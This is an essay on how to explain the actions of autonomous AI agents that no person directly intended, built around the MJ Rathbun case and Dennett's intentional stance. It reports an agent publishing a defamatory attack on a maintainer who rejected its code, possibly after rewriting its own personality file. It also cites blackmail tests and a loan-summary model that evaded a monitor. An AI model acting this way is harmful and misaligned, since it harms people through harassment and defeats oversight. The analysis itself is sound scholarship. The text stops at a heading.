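# Explaining the behaviour of autonomous multi-agent machines when no intention fixes their actions

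## What it means for no intention to fix a machine's actions

An autonomous machine selects its own actions while it runs, without a person approving each one. Examples include warehouse robots, trading programs and software assistants that work unattended. A multi-agent system consists of several such machines that act in a shared setting and affect one another. People choose the machines' training objective, task and surroundings, but often nobody chooses what one of them does at a given moment. This makes the behaviour harder to explain, because we usually explain an action by saying what somebody was trying to do. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed explaining it instead by the goals and beliefs that an observer ascribes to the machine, the history of its training, the policy it learned (roughly, which actions it takes in which situations), the reasons it states, or the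 dynamics of the group it belongs to.

### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026 an AI agent working under the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, rejected the change. Matplotlib's policy requires a human who can show that they understand any new code, and Shambaugh had written up this task as practice for beginners. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had just published (Willison, 2026). The post, about 1,100 words long, attributed the refusal to insecurity and prejudice, mixed invented details with real ones, and used personal information from around the web, as Shambaugh recounted in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

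The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model operate a computer on its owner's behalf. About six days after the post, the person who had set up the agent came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published the statement. By this account, the operator had told the agent to find bugs in open-source scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes as pull requests. The operator also had it set its own timed reminders to check for mentions and answer them, keep a website, and blog often about its work. The operator's day-to-day messages were a few words long, such as "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me".

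The operator denies ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. (Read literally, one clause of the denial means that the operator told the agent what to say, but the context suggests that a "not" is missing.) The operator says that after the agent reported the angry reactions, the only guidance they gave it was to act more professionally.

All of that rests on the operator's word, as does the claim that the agent switched between models from several companies. Outsiders have logs only of the activity on GitHub. The operator also published SOUL.md, the plain-English file that gives an OpenClaw agent its personality, and the agent's blog carried a matching copy without the last few lines. The match is weak support, since the operator could upload to that blog too.

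The GitHub data are better evidence, because they do not depend on the operator's honesty. Shambaugh used them to reconstruct 59 continuous hours of activity, at regular intervals day and night, which is not how a person types. The attack came eight hours in. The writing also suggests a machine wrote the posts, which have straight apostrophes and the habits of machine-written text, while the operator's statement has curly apostrophes and spelling mistakes. But the schedule does not rule out that somebody sent the agent one short order just before the attack. Shambaugh also finds the operator's account less credible because the operator stayed anonymous, was silent for six days, and gave an apology that begins with "If", as quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction,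 20% that the operator ordered or approved the post, and 5% that a human wrote it while posing as an AI.

If the operator ordered the post, the operator's intention explains it and the case needs no special theory. The puzzle arises only if the operator did not order it, which is more likely.

### General and particular intentions

An intention is a commitment to a course of action. A general intention covers a kind of result, such as "contribute to scientific software", while a particular intention settles a specific act, such as "publish this post about Shambaugh". By the operator's account, there were many general intentions but no particular ones.

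An intention fixes an act when, given the circumstances, only that act would carry it out. "Contribute to scientific software" leaves many acts open. After Shambaugh closed the request, the agent could have moved to another project, asked what a human reviewer would need to see, or done nothing, and each of these would have suited the operator's stated aim better than the attack did. The attack did fall under two other instructions, to blog often and to respond without asking. It arguably broke a third, since SOUL.md's "only real rule" forbids being an asshole. General intentions can overlap and conflict like this because nobody worked out beforehand what they would together require if a maintainer refused a contribution.

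The operator who told the agent "You respond, dont ask me" meant it to settle the matter but had no view about how. People often delegate like this, but usually to other people, whose own intentions then determine what they do. When an employee decides how to do a task, an explanation of the choice can also cite what the employee wanted to achieve. Much of the dispute is about whether an explanation of the agent's post can likewise cite what the agent wanted.

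The agent's personality file contains the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", and the operator could not tell Shambaugh when either line was added or changed. OpenClaw's standard file includes an invitation for the agent to rewrite it. Shambaugh therefore divides the undirected scenario into two possibilities. The operator may have written the file more or less as published, in which case the attack was predictable even though nobody intended it. Or the agent may have gradually edited the file to become more combative, in which case no human intended some of its standing instructions either. Shambaugh suspects a mixture of the two. Either way, an attack can be unintended and still foreseeable. Who should answer for the harm is a separate question, and *No One to Blame* (2026) uses this incident as a test case for it.

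### From a thermostat to a population

Machines differ in how much of their behaviour is determined by their designers' intentions, and those intentions determine much less of what the MJ Rathbun agent does than of what a very simple device does.

A thermostat is set to switch the heating on at 19.5 degrees and off at 20.5. One morning it starts the boiler at 3:12, while the owner is asleep. Nobody intended it to start at that moment, and the timing depended on the weather. But the owner wanted the room near 20 degrees and the designer chose a rule for keeping it there, and once the temperature reached 19.5, those choices left the device only one thing to do. A general intention therefore fixes each of the thermostat's acts through a rule that somebody understood.

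A hand-written program can have far more rules. One rule might close any pull request after 60 days without a reply from its author. The programmer decides every condition but not which requests will meet them, and may never have considered a contributor who is in hospital on day 60. With hundreds of rules, the combinations will surprise even the programmer. Yet when the program does something odd, an engineer can find the line that produced it, and can often ask the programmer what the line was for.

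A trained machine has a policy instead of such a line. The policy maps what the machine has observed to the actions it may take, with their probabilities. In the usual notation, π(a | h) is the probability of action a after the history of observations h. A thermostat also has a policy, in which every probability is 0 or 1. In a modern AI system, the policy is stored as billions of numerical settings that no person writes.

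Training sets those numbers. A computer produces outputs using the current values, compares the outputs with some standard, adjusts the values slightly to bring the outputs closer to it, and repeats this an enormous number of times. For a language model, the first standard is existing text, and the adjustments raise the probability of the word that came next in that text.

Later stages of training often use a reward, a number from which the training process calculates how to strengthen or weaken the machine's tendencies to act. People or other programs score the machine's answers, and the process makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Nothing in this procedure requires the machine to want the reward, although the word suggests a treat.

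A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, describes agentic AI as language models that plan actions, call external tools and carry out tasks with minimal human oversight. Ordinary software gives the model a text containing its instructions, its saved notes and the latest events, and the model produces more text. If that text includes a command, such as one to publish a page, the software executes it, adds the result to the input and runs the model again. Each research agent in *Agents of Chaos* ran as a long-lived service with a human owner, its own virtual machine, persistent storage and an email account.

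The developers of a language model decide what text to train on, what to reward and when to stop. The operator chooses the instructions, the tools and how closely to supervise the agent. Nobody decides the value of π for the case in which a maintainer closes the agent's request because an AI wrote it. Training may have included nothing quite like that case. The policy still gives probabilities for it, because the settings that training fixed for other cases apply to every input.

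Even when no intention fixes a machine's actions, the policy and the input together fix the probability of every possible output, and a random draw selects one. The probability of an exact text is the product of the probabilities of its successive words, each given the words before it. If each word of an 1,100-word post had an even chance of appearing, the whole post would have a probability of about one in 10 to the power of 331. That exact post would be very unlikely even if *some* angry post was nearly certain. An explanation therefore has to explain the post under some description, such as "an angry post".

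At the far end of the scale, many trained machines act on one another. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened shortly before the matplotlib incident, claimed 1.5 million registered agents within 72 hours, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026). Security researchers then traced them to about 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents each. The operator of such a site decides who may register and what each agent can read, and owners decide how to set up their agents, but nobody decides which agents will answer which, what phrases will catch on, or what the site will be like after a month.

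The group can also influence the single machine. The MJ Rathbun agent's operator says it spent time on Moltbook early on, and Shambaugh treats this as one possible source of the changes in its personality file. It is uncertain how much of the site's activity came from machines. Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that humans posing as bots produced 54% of it.

### Acts, tendencies and group patterns

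The publication of the post on 11 February 2026 was a single act with a particular chain of events behind it. The best evidence about it would be a full log of the model's inputs and outputs.

A disposition to meet refusals with public attacks is a tendency across many similar situations, so the evidence for it has to come from repeated observations. When the AI company Anthropic tested whether models would commit blackmail and other harmful acts in invented office scenarios, it calculated each rate from 100 samples (*Agentic misalignment*). For MJ Rathbun there is only one episode, in which it published the attack, a second similar post and then an apology, and it attacked no one else. That is very little evidence of a tendency, and if the operator did rotate between models, it is unclear whose tendency it would be.

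A pattern across a group belongs to neither category. For example, the ratio of agents to owners on Moltbook is a property of the whole population rather than of any single agent.

An explanation that works for one of these can fail for another. The agent seems to have had a blog template with blanks for the day's lesson and key insight. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* takes this as a sign that somebody had instructed the agent to narrate every bug fix as a personal discovery. Such an instruction would explain why the agent tended to turn small events into first-person drama, but not why it made Shambaugh the villain on 11 February.

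Much of the remaining confusion goes away once a question includes an alternative. A contrastive question has the form "why this rather than that?", and its answer depends on what "that" is. The agent attacked Shambaugh rather than some other maintainer because Shambaugh closed its request. This doesn't explain why it published a post rather than just leaving a rude comment, since the closed request could have prompted either. It published a post because it had a website and a standing instruction to blog about its dealings on GitHub. Both explanations can be true of the same act without competing.

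The same device works for tendencies. Suppose the agent really was disposed to fight refusals. The lines in SOUL.md about not standing down are the obvious candidate for explaining why it would fight rather than move on to the next project, and a test would run the same model many times with and without those lines. But the model can write a fluent denunciation rather than gibberish because of its training, not because of the file.

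At the level of the group, one can ask why Moltbook had 1.5 million registered agents after three days rather than a number closer to its 17,000 owners. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* reports that the site did not limit the rate of registration, and that one researcher showed a single agent could create hundreds of thousands of accounts. Knowing everything that any one agent believed or wanted would add almost nothing to this explanation.

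### Whether the machine intended it

Saying that no human intended an act leaves open whether the machine did. In its tests Anthropic never instructed a model to blackmail anyone, although its researchers were looking for scenarios that would bring out harmful behaviour and built them to leave the models no other way to reach their goals. The company nonetheless writes that the models "independently and intentionally choose harmful actions". Nobody gave the order, so the models acted independently at least in that sense, but the claim that they acted intentionally needs a separate argument.

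Both sides can cite the MJ Rathbun agent. It looked up Shambaugh's past contributions, wrote the post, uploaded it and then linked to it from the closed request. These steps all lead towards one result, and in a person they would be good evidence of commitment to a course of action. A sceptic can answer that a model trained on human writing has seen many such quarrels, and that repeatedly feeding the model its own last step will tend to make it continue a quarrel once begun. The two descriptions may be compatible. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a thing has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts what it does, whatever its underlying mechanism.

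## Treating a machine as if it had beliefs and desires

Dennett's standard example was a chess computer. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he distinguished three "stances" that a person playing against it could take to predict its next move.

Taking the physical stance means predicting what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of nature. In principle, one could predict the chess computer's move this way by tracing the electricity from the keyboard through every circuit to the printed output. Nobody could finish the calculation, so people mostly take the physical stance towards computers when something has gone wrong. For example, they predict that a machine will do nothing because it isn't plugged in.

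Taking the design stance means predicting what a thing will do by assuming that it works as it is supposed to. A typist can predict that the typewriter's bell will ring as the carriage nears the margin without knowing what the bell is made of. Someone with the chess program's code could predict its move by following the instructions, as long as no part malfunctions.

Taking the intentional stance means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone playing a chess computer, for example, works out the best move in the position and expects the computer to make it. In 1971, Dennett already thought this was a player's best hope, because the leading chess programs had become too complex for their own designers to predict from the code.

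People can switch between stances as needed. If the MJ Rathbun agent's computer had lost power, anyone could have predicted from the physical stance that the posts would stop. From the design stance, the operator could predict that timed reminders would keep the agent checking for mentions. But neither stance offers a practical way to predict what the agent would write to a maintainer who had just turned it down.

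### Predicting a move in Go

Dennett's book *The Intentional Stance* (1987) sets out the method as a series of steps, which a game of Go can illustrate. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. Suppose a program is playing White, and Black has just left a group of nine white stones with only one empty point beside it.

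1. Decide to treat the program as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe in its situation. It should know the rules, the positions of the stones, and that Black can capture the nine stones next turn.
3. Work out what it ought to want. A Go player wants to win.
4. Work out what an agent with those beliefs and desires ought to do. Losing the group would cost White about 18 points, nine for the stones and nine for the territory under them. If no other move is worth that much, and a stone on the last empty point would let the group escape, White should play there.

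The prediction is that the program will play on that point. Nothing in the reasoning refers to its code, its training or its chips.

If the program makes an unexpected move, the predictor will usually revise the beliefs or goals ascribed to it before giving up the assumption that it is rational, as Dennett observed that we do with people. DeepMind trained AlphaGo, the first Go program to beat a leading professional, to win games regardless of the margin. When ahead, it often gave up points for a safer position. Anyone who ascribed to it the goal of winning by as much as possible would keep getting those moves wrong, and could correct the predictions by changing the goal to winning as surely as possible.

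This repair does not work for some failures. In 2023 the amateur player Kellin Pelrine repeatedly beat KataGo, a program much stronger than any human, by slowly surrounding large groups of stones that it failed to defend in time. Although one can say that KataGo believed the groups were safe, nobody would have arrived at that belief by asking what a strong player ought to believe, so the explanation has to come from how the program works. Dennett had warned that weaknesses in a machine's design can make intentional predictions fail, much as malfunctions make predictions from the design stance fail.

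Even a successful prediction from the intentional stance is rough. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, estimated that in chess the stance can usually rule out only 90% of the legal moves, which leaves three when 30 are legal.

### Why the stance needs no designer

We can treat a machine as if it had beliefs and desires even when nobody intended the move it made. Dennett imagined a planet whose inhabitants resemble nothing on Earth. If natural selection has shaped them, they will mostly respond to common dangers and opportunities in ways that help them survive and reproduce. A visitor who works out what those dangers and opportunities are can ascribe beliefs and desires to the creatures and predict what they will do, even though nobody designed them.

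The stance does need some reason to expect rational behaviour. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) recounts an argument by the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who imagined a creature that had become rational entirely by accident. If we knew this, she argued, we would be foolish to expect its rational behaviour to continue. For a trained machine, training provides the reason, because it strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, whether or not anybody foresaw it.

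*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* (Angelou, 2024) recommends the intentional stance for language models for a similar reason. A model arrives at its solutions through training, so its developers have no written solution to consult from the design stance. A commenter replied that models still had "shocking gaps", such as invented facts, and that intentional predictions fail there.

The fact that no human intended the attack on Shambaugh does not rule out explaining it by the agent's beliefs and desires. A better reason for caution is that people ascribed motives to the agent only after the attack. An observer who had been told beforehand only that the agent wanted its change merged might just as easily have predicted a polite second request.

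### What a thing is for and what its designer intended

The design stance seems to work less well when no designer chose the act, but that depends on what "design" means. Vermaas and colleagues found Dennett using the word in two ways. Sometimes he assumes only that a thing has a purpose and parts whose functions serve it. At other times he also assumes a designer who gave it that purpose, and he even treats natural selection as such a designer, calling it "Mother Nature".

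Vermaas and colleagues therefore split the stance into a teleological design stance and an intentional designer stance. In the first, the person making the prediction assigns the purpose and functions, and so says what the object is for. In the second, that person supposes that another rational agent assigned them, and says what that designer intended.

What an object is for, or what it functions as, can differ from what anyone intended it to do. An old flat iron can be for holding a door open, although its maker meant it for pressing clothes. After a gas explosion, engineers may report that a light switch functioned as a detonator, without implying that anyone installed it to blow up the building.

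In other cases, asking what a thing would be good for gives a wrong or at least doubtful answer. Some Babylonian vessels containing iron and copper would work as batteries, so some people have called them batteries. The rival explanation is that they held sacred scrolls, which their makers believed the metals would protect from divine terror. Similarly, some online forms ask European customers for their state as well as their country, which makes little sense unless we suppose that the designer had American addresses in mind.

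The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Matthew Ratcliffe object that there can be no design without a designer. Fodor granted that nature contains order, but thought that calling it design presupposes somebody's intentions. Vermaas and colleagues reply that the intentional designer stance does presuppose such intentions, but the teleological stance need not.

Only the teleological reading applies to an act that nobody chose. We can say that the post about Shambaugh served to put public pressure on a maintainer without supposing that anyone meant it to. But calling the switch a detonator explains how the building blew up, not why it had a switch. Similarly, the pressure the post put on Shambaugh doesn't explain why the agent wrote it, unless the effects of similar earlier behaviour helped produce the agent's tendency to act this way, for instance because training had rewarded that behaviour. The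 other reading still applies to anything somebody designed, such as the timed reminders and any line of SOUL.md that the operator wrote.

### Judging a decision by beliefs and goals

People who lose out from a machine's decision often want to know whether it was justified. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that an account of the machine's beliefs and goals is often enough to judge this. The argument is about systems that learn from labelled examples, such as a network that scores prisoners for parole, and it runs roughly as follows:

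1. A machine that takes over a human's job of making decisions should, by default, meet the standards that we apply to humans in that job.
2. We judge human decisions by what the person believed and wanted, and we don't demand a scan of the person's brain.
3. Such explanations are good enough in their own right, because they are short enough to understand and they let us predict what the decision-maker would do in other cases.
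4. Ascribing beliefs and goals to a trained machine also makes its decisions easier to predict.
5. Researchers have techniques for finding out which beliefs to ascribe.
6. Therefore, an explanation by beliefs and goals will often be enough to judge whether a machine's decision was justified.

To support the second and third steps, Zerilli imagines a town council that bans tall buildings. One explanation is that the councillors wanted to protect the area's recreational facilities and believed this required the ban. Scans of their brains before the vote would give a far more complete explanation, but a resident who wants to challenge the ban needs the one that states what they wanted and believed. Zerilli adds that it makes little sense to demand more of neural networks than of people, since nobody can follow the workings of a human brain step by step either.

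Zerilli counts both the facts the parole network receives about the prisoner and the generalisations it learned in training as its beliefs. Its goal is to assign a risk score. Suppose the network has learned to rate people as high-risk if they are over 21 and committed an offence above 8 on a ten-point scale of seriousness, if they have a long record, or if they have behaved badly in prison. Anyone can then predict that it will rate a well-behaved 18-year-old first offender, whose offence scores 7, as low-risk.

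Real systems can be nearly as easy to predict. Zerilli cites Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, who could predict the ratings of a risk tool that used 137 variables from just two of them, age and number of previous convictions. (That tool was probably not a neural network.)

To find the generalisations a network has learned, researchers change parts of an input and see how the output changes. One such technique, LIME, showed that a network for telling wolves from huskies relied on whether the picture had snow in it. In intentional terms, the network believed that snow indicates a wolf. Knowing this is enough to reject the classification as unjustified.

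One weakness of this approach is that it assumes an explanation that predicts well has found the reason. Suppose a parole network never receives a prisoner's race, but uses criminal history and age, which correlate with race. An explanation that cites race might predict the network's scores accurately. Zerilli concedes that this explanation would be somewhat misleading but still calls it valuable because it points to a real correlation. But a prisoner's lawyer would surely want to know whether the network had used race or only something correlated with it.

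Zerilli also accepts that some cases need a deeper explanation. Engineers must know how a machine works to repair it. A machine may also rely on a correlation that nobody understands. For example, one system linked asthma with recovery from pneumonia, which makes sense only to someone who knows that hospitals treat asthmatic patients more aggressively.

The argument fits language-model agents less well than it fits parole scores. Zerilli assumes that the machine has no ulterior motives, and considers this safe because the systems in question are too simple to deceive anyone. That assumption is much less safe for an agent that plans over many steps and writes its own account of what it is doing. Part of the argument still applies. If the MJ Rathbun agent took a closed pull request as proof of prejudice and set out to shame the maintainer, we know enough to say that its post was unjustified,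 but not enough to prevent another like it.

### From a good explanation to a real agent

Zerilli doesn't claim that machines literally have beliefs. List (2025) goes further in *Can AI systems have free will?*, arguing that some AI systems may really be agents because of how we have to explain their behaviour.

List thinks that defining agency by predictability, as Dennett at times did, makes it depend too much on the observer. List instead treats successful explanation as evidence of agency. A driving licence is likewise evidence that somebody can drive, but having one isn't what makes them able to. Physicists take gravity to exist on similar evidence, since assuming it best explains how bodies move. By the same reasoning, if we can't explain a system well without treating it as an agent, we have evidence that it is one. List argues that this is true of some AI systems, because a description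 of their low-level algorithms leaves out what they can do.

List excludes the thermostat and the chess computer from agency. We can describe a chess computer as a device that turns each position into another according to a fixed rule, with no mention of choice, so we don't need to call it an agent. Excluding the chess computer is odd, since Dennett introduced the intentional stance for chess computers because no other way of predicting them was manageable. List concedes in a footnote that the exclusion may not work. If the only way to state the fixed rule is to say that the machine picks the move that scores best by its objective, the description still treats the machine as choosing.

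The disagreement is about what "can't explain without it" means. If it means that other explanations are too hard for us, the evidence depends on our abilities as well as on the machine. Better tools for tracing a network's workings would then weaken the case that the machine is an agent, even if the machine hadn't changed.

On a second and better reading of List, if a machine's goals make a difference to its actions as a person's intentions do, an explanation that leaves them out misses something, no matter how good our tools are. For example, we explain why somebody raised an arm at a meeting by the intention to vote yes. The arm would have stayed down without that intention, and the same intention would have raised it even if the neurons had fired a little differently. The exact pattern of neurons is too specific to explain the act, however well we understand it. List makes the same case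 for corporations.

On this reading, researchers could test the claim by changing the goal we ascribe to a machine, keeping other things as similar as possible, and seeing whether its actions change. They would then keep the goal and vary the details. Nobody has done this for the MJ Rathbun agent.

### Useful descriptions and true ones

Astronomers once predicted the positions of the stars very well by supposing that the stars sat on a rotating sphere, but there is no sphere. A sceptic can likewise say that supposing a machine has beliefs gives good predictions even though it has none.

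In 1971 Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour we can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and pointed out that a system can meet this definition without really having them. Twenty years later, in *Real Patterns*, he compared beliefs with centres of gravity. An object's centre of gravity is a mathematical point, so nobody will find it by taking the object apart. But it has a role in physics, unlike other well-defined points such as Dennett's "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost.

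To explain the difference, Dennett printed six rectangles of 900 dots. Each began as the same five black bars, to which he added random errors, few in some rectangles and many in others. Sending a rectangle dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. If only nine dots are wrong, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer bits, since the list needs only about 70. With 225 wrong dots, the list needs about 725 bits, which is still a saving. With half the dots wrong, this method saves nothing, and the bars are no longer visible. Dennett's rule is that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone has found that description.

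If the description "it is trying to win", together with a list of exceptions, is shorter than a full record of a machine's moves, then it captures something real in the machine's behaviour, even if there are many exceptions.

Millhouse's *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) disputes this justification. Dennett treats a simple model of a complicated system as a compressed version of its detailed behaviour, but Millhouse argues that the way data scientists work complicates that picture. For example, nobody could reconstruct a game from the short description "It is trying to win" without also knowing a great deal about Go.

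A harder case for Dennett is a machine that behaves as if it had beliefs but has nothing inside that could serve as beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block. In the adapted version, a table stores a language model's answers to a huge set of questions, so it gives the same answers to those questions as the model. If predicting behaviour is all that matters to whether something has beliefs, then the table has the model's beliefs, which is hard to accept.

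List can avoid this conclusion because evidence from inside a system can outweigh evidence from its behaviour. Researchers who look inside real language models find more than a table. List cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who in 2023 found individual units in language models that reliably track where places are and when events happened. Stored information isn't yet a belief, but it is the kind of evidence a sceptic should ask for.

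### Borrowed purposes

The words on a shopping list are about milk and eggs only because the person who wrote the list was thinking about milk and eggs. The philosopher John Searle held that a computer's symbols, too, are about something only because the people who make and use the computer take them to be. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, where "intentionality" means being about something, not doing something on purpose. The shopper's own thoughts have original intentionality. Searle thought that only biology was known to produce the original kind. In *The AI-Stance*, Strasser and Wilby quote his view that "mental states are biological phenomena", like digestion.

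Dennett attacked the distinction in "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality", a chapter of the 1987 book. In his thought experiment, someone who wants to see the 25th century builds a robot to carry their hibernating body there. The builder can't foresee what the robot will meet on the way, so they make it able to find energy, avoid dangers and set its own subgoals, some of which may conflict with the builder's interests. By Searle's reasoning, the robot has only the purposes it borrows from its builder. Dennett argued that we are in the same position, because natural selection built us as machines for preserving genes, so if the robot's purposes don't count because they are borrowed, ours don't count either.

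Searle can answer that natural selection has no mind and therefore no purposes to pass on to us, so our intentionality would be original and come from our brains. This seems a fair answer to the comparison with genes, but it also makes it harder to argue that a machine's intentionality is borrowed when its makers didn't intend what it did. The words in the attack on Shambaugh got their meaning from English speakers, but if the operator's account is true, the aim of discrediting Shambaugh can't have come from the operator, who had no such aim.

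Searle called a further category "as-if" intentionality. When we say that water wants to run downhill, we are using a figure of speech, and nobody thinks the water has a wish, either original or borrowed. The agent is hard to put in this category because we can predict the water's course just as well from the slope, but we have no way to predict a language model's behaviour that works as well as talking about its beliefs and desires.

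Strasser and Wilby reply to Searle that living things may not be the only things that can have agency. This leaves open the possibility of a machine with agency but does not show that any machine has it. The dispute matters less than it seems to for predicting and explaining behaviour. Dennett noted that a player will predict the same chess move whether the computer has "beliefs" or merely an "information-store". Whether the machine has beliefs of its own matters more when we ask if it deserves blame.

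### Too many explanations that fit

Smith and colleagues raise a problem for prediction itself. They describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triangle in which knowing any two corners lets us make a good guess at the third. We know that dogs want food, so if a dog walks past an unattended sandwich, we can guess that it hasn't noticed the sandwich. With a language model, we often know only what it did, so we have to guess both what it believed and what it wanted.

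Many pairs of belief and goal will then fit the same act. Each pair below would explain the attack on Shambaugh, and each suggests a different change that should have prevented it.

| Belief ascribed to the agent | Goal ascribed to the agent | A change that should have prevented the post |
|---|---|---|
| Shambaugh refused the code out of prejudice | Expose unfair treatment | Evidence that Shambaugh applied the rule fairly |
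| Public pressure makes maintainers give way | Get the code merged | Evidence that pressure makes them more stubborn |
| The operator wants frequent, dramatic posts | Follow the operator's instructions | An instruction to stop blogging |
| The text so far is a story about a wronged programmer | Continue the story | The same facts without the dramatic personality file |

Knowing what an animal needs to survive narrows the choice of beliefs and desires to ascribe to it. Dennett relied on this for the creatures on the imaginary planet. He admitted that one can't ascribe beliefs without desires or desires without beliefs, but said that the creatures' survival needs help to determine both. A language model has no such obvious needs. Angelou suggests that its broad goal is to model text, much as the goal of humans is to reproduce. Smith and colleagues doubt that an aim this abstract helps. Every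 animal's "goal" is in some sense to spread its genes, but animals don't think about that, and we predict what they will do this afternoon from their hunger and fear.

A model's beliefs are also hard to determine. A small change in context can lead it to assert the opposite of what it asserted before. In a pure conversation, its statements may be the only evidence of what it believes, whereas a person who lies will often do something that reveals the lie.

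Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers had trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries in more critical language, which the monitor didn't penalise. It may have planned to hide its reasons, or it may have picked up a habit of writing critically about some nationalities, without any belief about the monitor. Smith and colleagues expected the habit, because the task was so narrow, but the summaries alone don't show which explanation is right.

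Researchers can choose between explanations by changing the situation and seeing which one keeps predicting correctly, as in the last column of the table. This is far easier with a language model than with a dog, since they can run the model as often as they like. But the new prompt may itself change what the model believes or lead it to play a part, so the test can alter what it is supposed to measure. Smith and colleagues see some promise in agents that use tools, because an agent's actions can contradict its statements. Researchers have also devised numerical measures of how well a given goal predicts behaviour, which at least let them compare candidate goals.

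Some of the uncertainty may never go away. Smith and colleagues suggest that when I tell someone I left my keycard at home, there may be no fact about whether I believe it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or just somewhere in the house. People manage perfectly well with such vague beliefs. But the rows of the table differ more than these beliefs do, and anyone who wants to prevent another such post needs to know which row is closest to the truth.

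### A separate stance for AI

Strasser and Wilby propose a new stance, the AI-stance, for machines that people interact with socially. Someone who takes this stance treats the machine as fully rational about means but not at all rational about ends. The machine can find good ways to reach a goal, perhaps better ones than any human could, but it can't compare, evaluate or reconsider goals. Its goals come from the people who build and use it.

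Strasser and Wilby think that the design stance underrates such machines, which choose means intelligently within the area they were built for. They think the intentional stance overrates them, because it suggests an agent that can question its own aims. Some philosophers would conclude that such an agent is morally responsible for what it does, but Strasser and Wilby find it senseless to blame a computer.

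The AI-stance partly fits the MJ Rathbun case. A person in the agent's position might have asked whether a small speed improvement was worth a public attack on a volunteer. Someone taking the AI-stance would expect the agent to skip that question and keep looking for ways to reach its goal.

Strasser and Wilby's AI-stance assumes that these machines work only in limited areas and that people fix their ends from outside. Language-model agents now work across many areas, and the MJ Rathbun agent may itself have added "Don't stand down" to its personality file. If it did, an observer who treated its ends as fixed would have been relying on outdated information. One could argue that rewriting a file is not the same as reconsidering one's ends, since the model may only have been producing text that fitted what came before. That would preserve the AI-stance as a theory of what machines are, but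 the observer's prediction would still have been wrong.

It is also doubtful that the AI-stance is a new stance. Another commenter on Angelou's essay pointed out that people who say a thermostat "wants" to keep a room warm don't expect it to make long-term plans. They already use one version of the intentional stance for thermostats and another for humans, and will have to learn from experience which version works for language models.

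## Testing whether a goal explains the behaviour

Saying that a machine has a goal is useful only if the goal predicts its behaviour better than a simpler description does. Researchers have turned this idea into several calculations, which answer different questions because they compare the goal with different alternatives. Most of their examples use small grids of squares, where a computer can work out the best move towards any goal.

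### Agent or device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of predicting the path of a yellow triangle through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. At each step the triangle moves up, down, left or right.

One way is to treat the triangle as a device whose next move depends only on its last move and what is directly in front of it. With four possible last moves and six possible things in front (a wall, an empty square or one of the four balloons), there are 24 situations. A table with one move for each situation describes a device completely, apart from occasional random errors. The other way is to treat the triangle as an agent that takes the shortest route to one of the balloons, again with some errors. The observer doesn't know which table, balloon or error rate is right, so the calculation averages over all of them.

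Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the triangle is an agent. If both hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, it is

P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

The probability of any exact path is tiny, so Orseau and colleagues report its negative natural logarithm, called the loss. A lower loss means a better prediction, and each extra unit of loss corresponds to a probability about 2.7 times lower.

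When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the loss was 18.01 for the device hypothesis and 37.48 for the agent hypothesis. We can roughly reconstruct the device figure. A tight circle involves only four of the 24 situations, and each comes up about six times. The first time, the observer gives each move a probability of 1/4. After one right turn there, the observer gives that turn a probability of 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7 and so on. Over six visits these probabilities multiply to 1/84, which is a loss of 4.43, and four such situations add up to about 17.7. The agent hypothesis has a higher loss than the 34.7 we would get by guessing every move at random, because circling brings the triangle no closer to any balloon. The difference between 37.48 and 18.01 makes "device" nearly 300 million times more likely than "agent".

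When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the losses were 18.16 for the device and 11.31 for the agent. The difference is 6.85, and e^6.85 is about 940, so at even prior odds "agent" is about 940 times likelier, a probability of 99.9%. But an observer who had expected only one such triangle in a thousand to be an agent would now consider the two explanations about equally likely.

The triangle doesn't have to be efficient to count as an agent. On another run it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough. The odds were still nearly 100,000 to one in favour of "agent", because a table of reactions predicted such a long route even less well.

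The result depends heavily on which hypotheses the observer allows. On one path, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, then turned away and went to the green one. The device hypothesis had a loss of 64.5. The agent hypothesis did worse, with a loss of 92.1, if agents had to keep the same goal throughout, but much better, with a loss of 30.3, if they could occasionally change goals. On another path, the triangle made 100 random moves, and the method gave a 92% probability that it was a device. But random guessing would have predicted those moves better than either hypothesis did, so the 92% means only that the device hypothesis was the better of two poor descriptions.

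The method therefore compares how well two specified descriptions predict a path. For the MJ Rathbun agent, an alternative to "it wanted its code merged" might be "it continues whatever quarrel is in its input". To compare them, somebody would have to state both precisely enough to give every possible reply a probability.

### How much a goal helps

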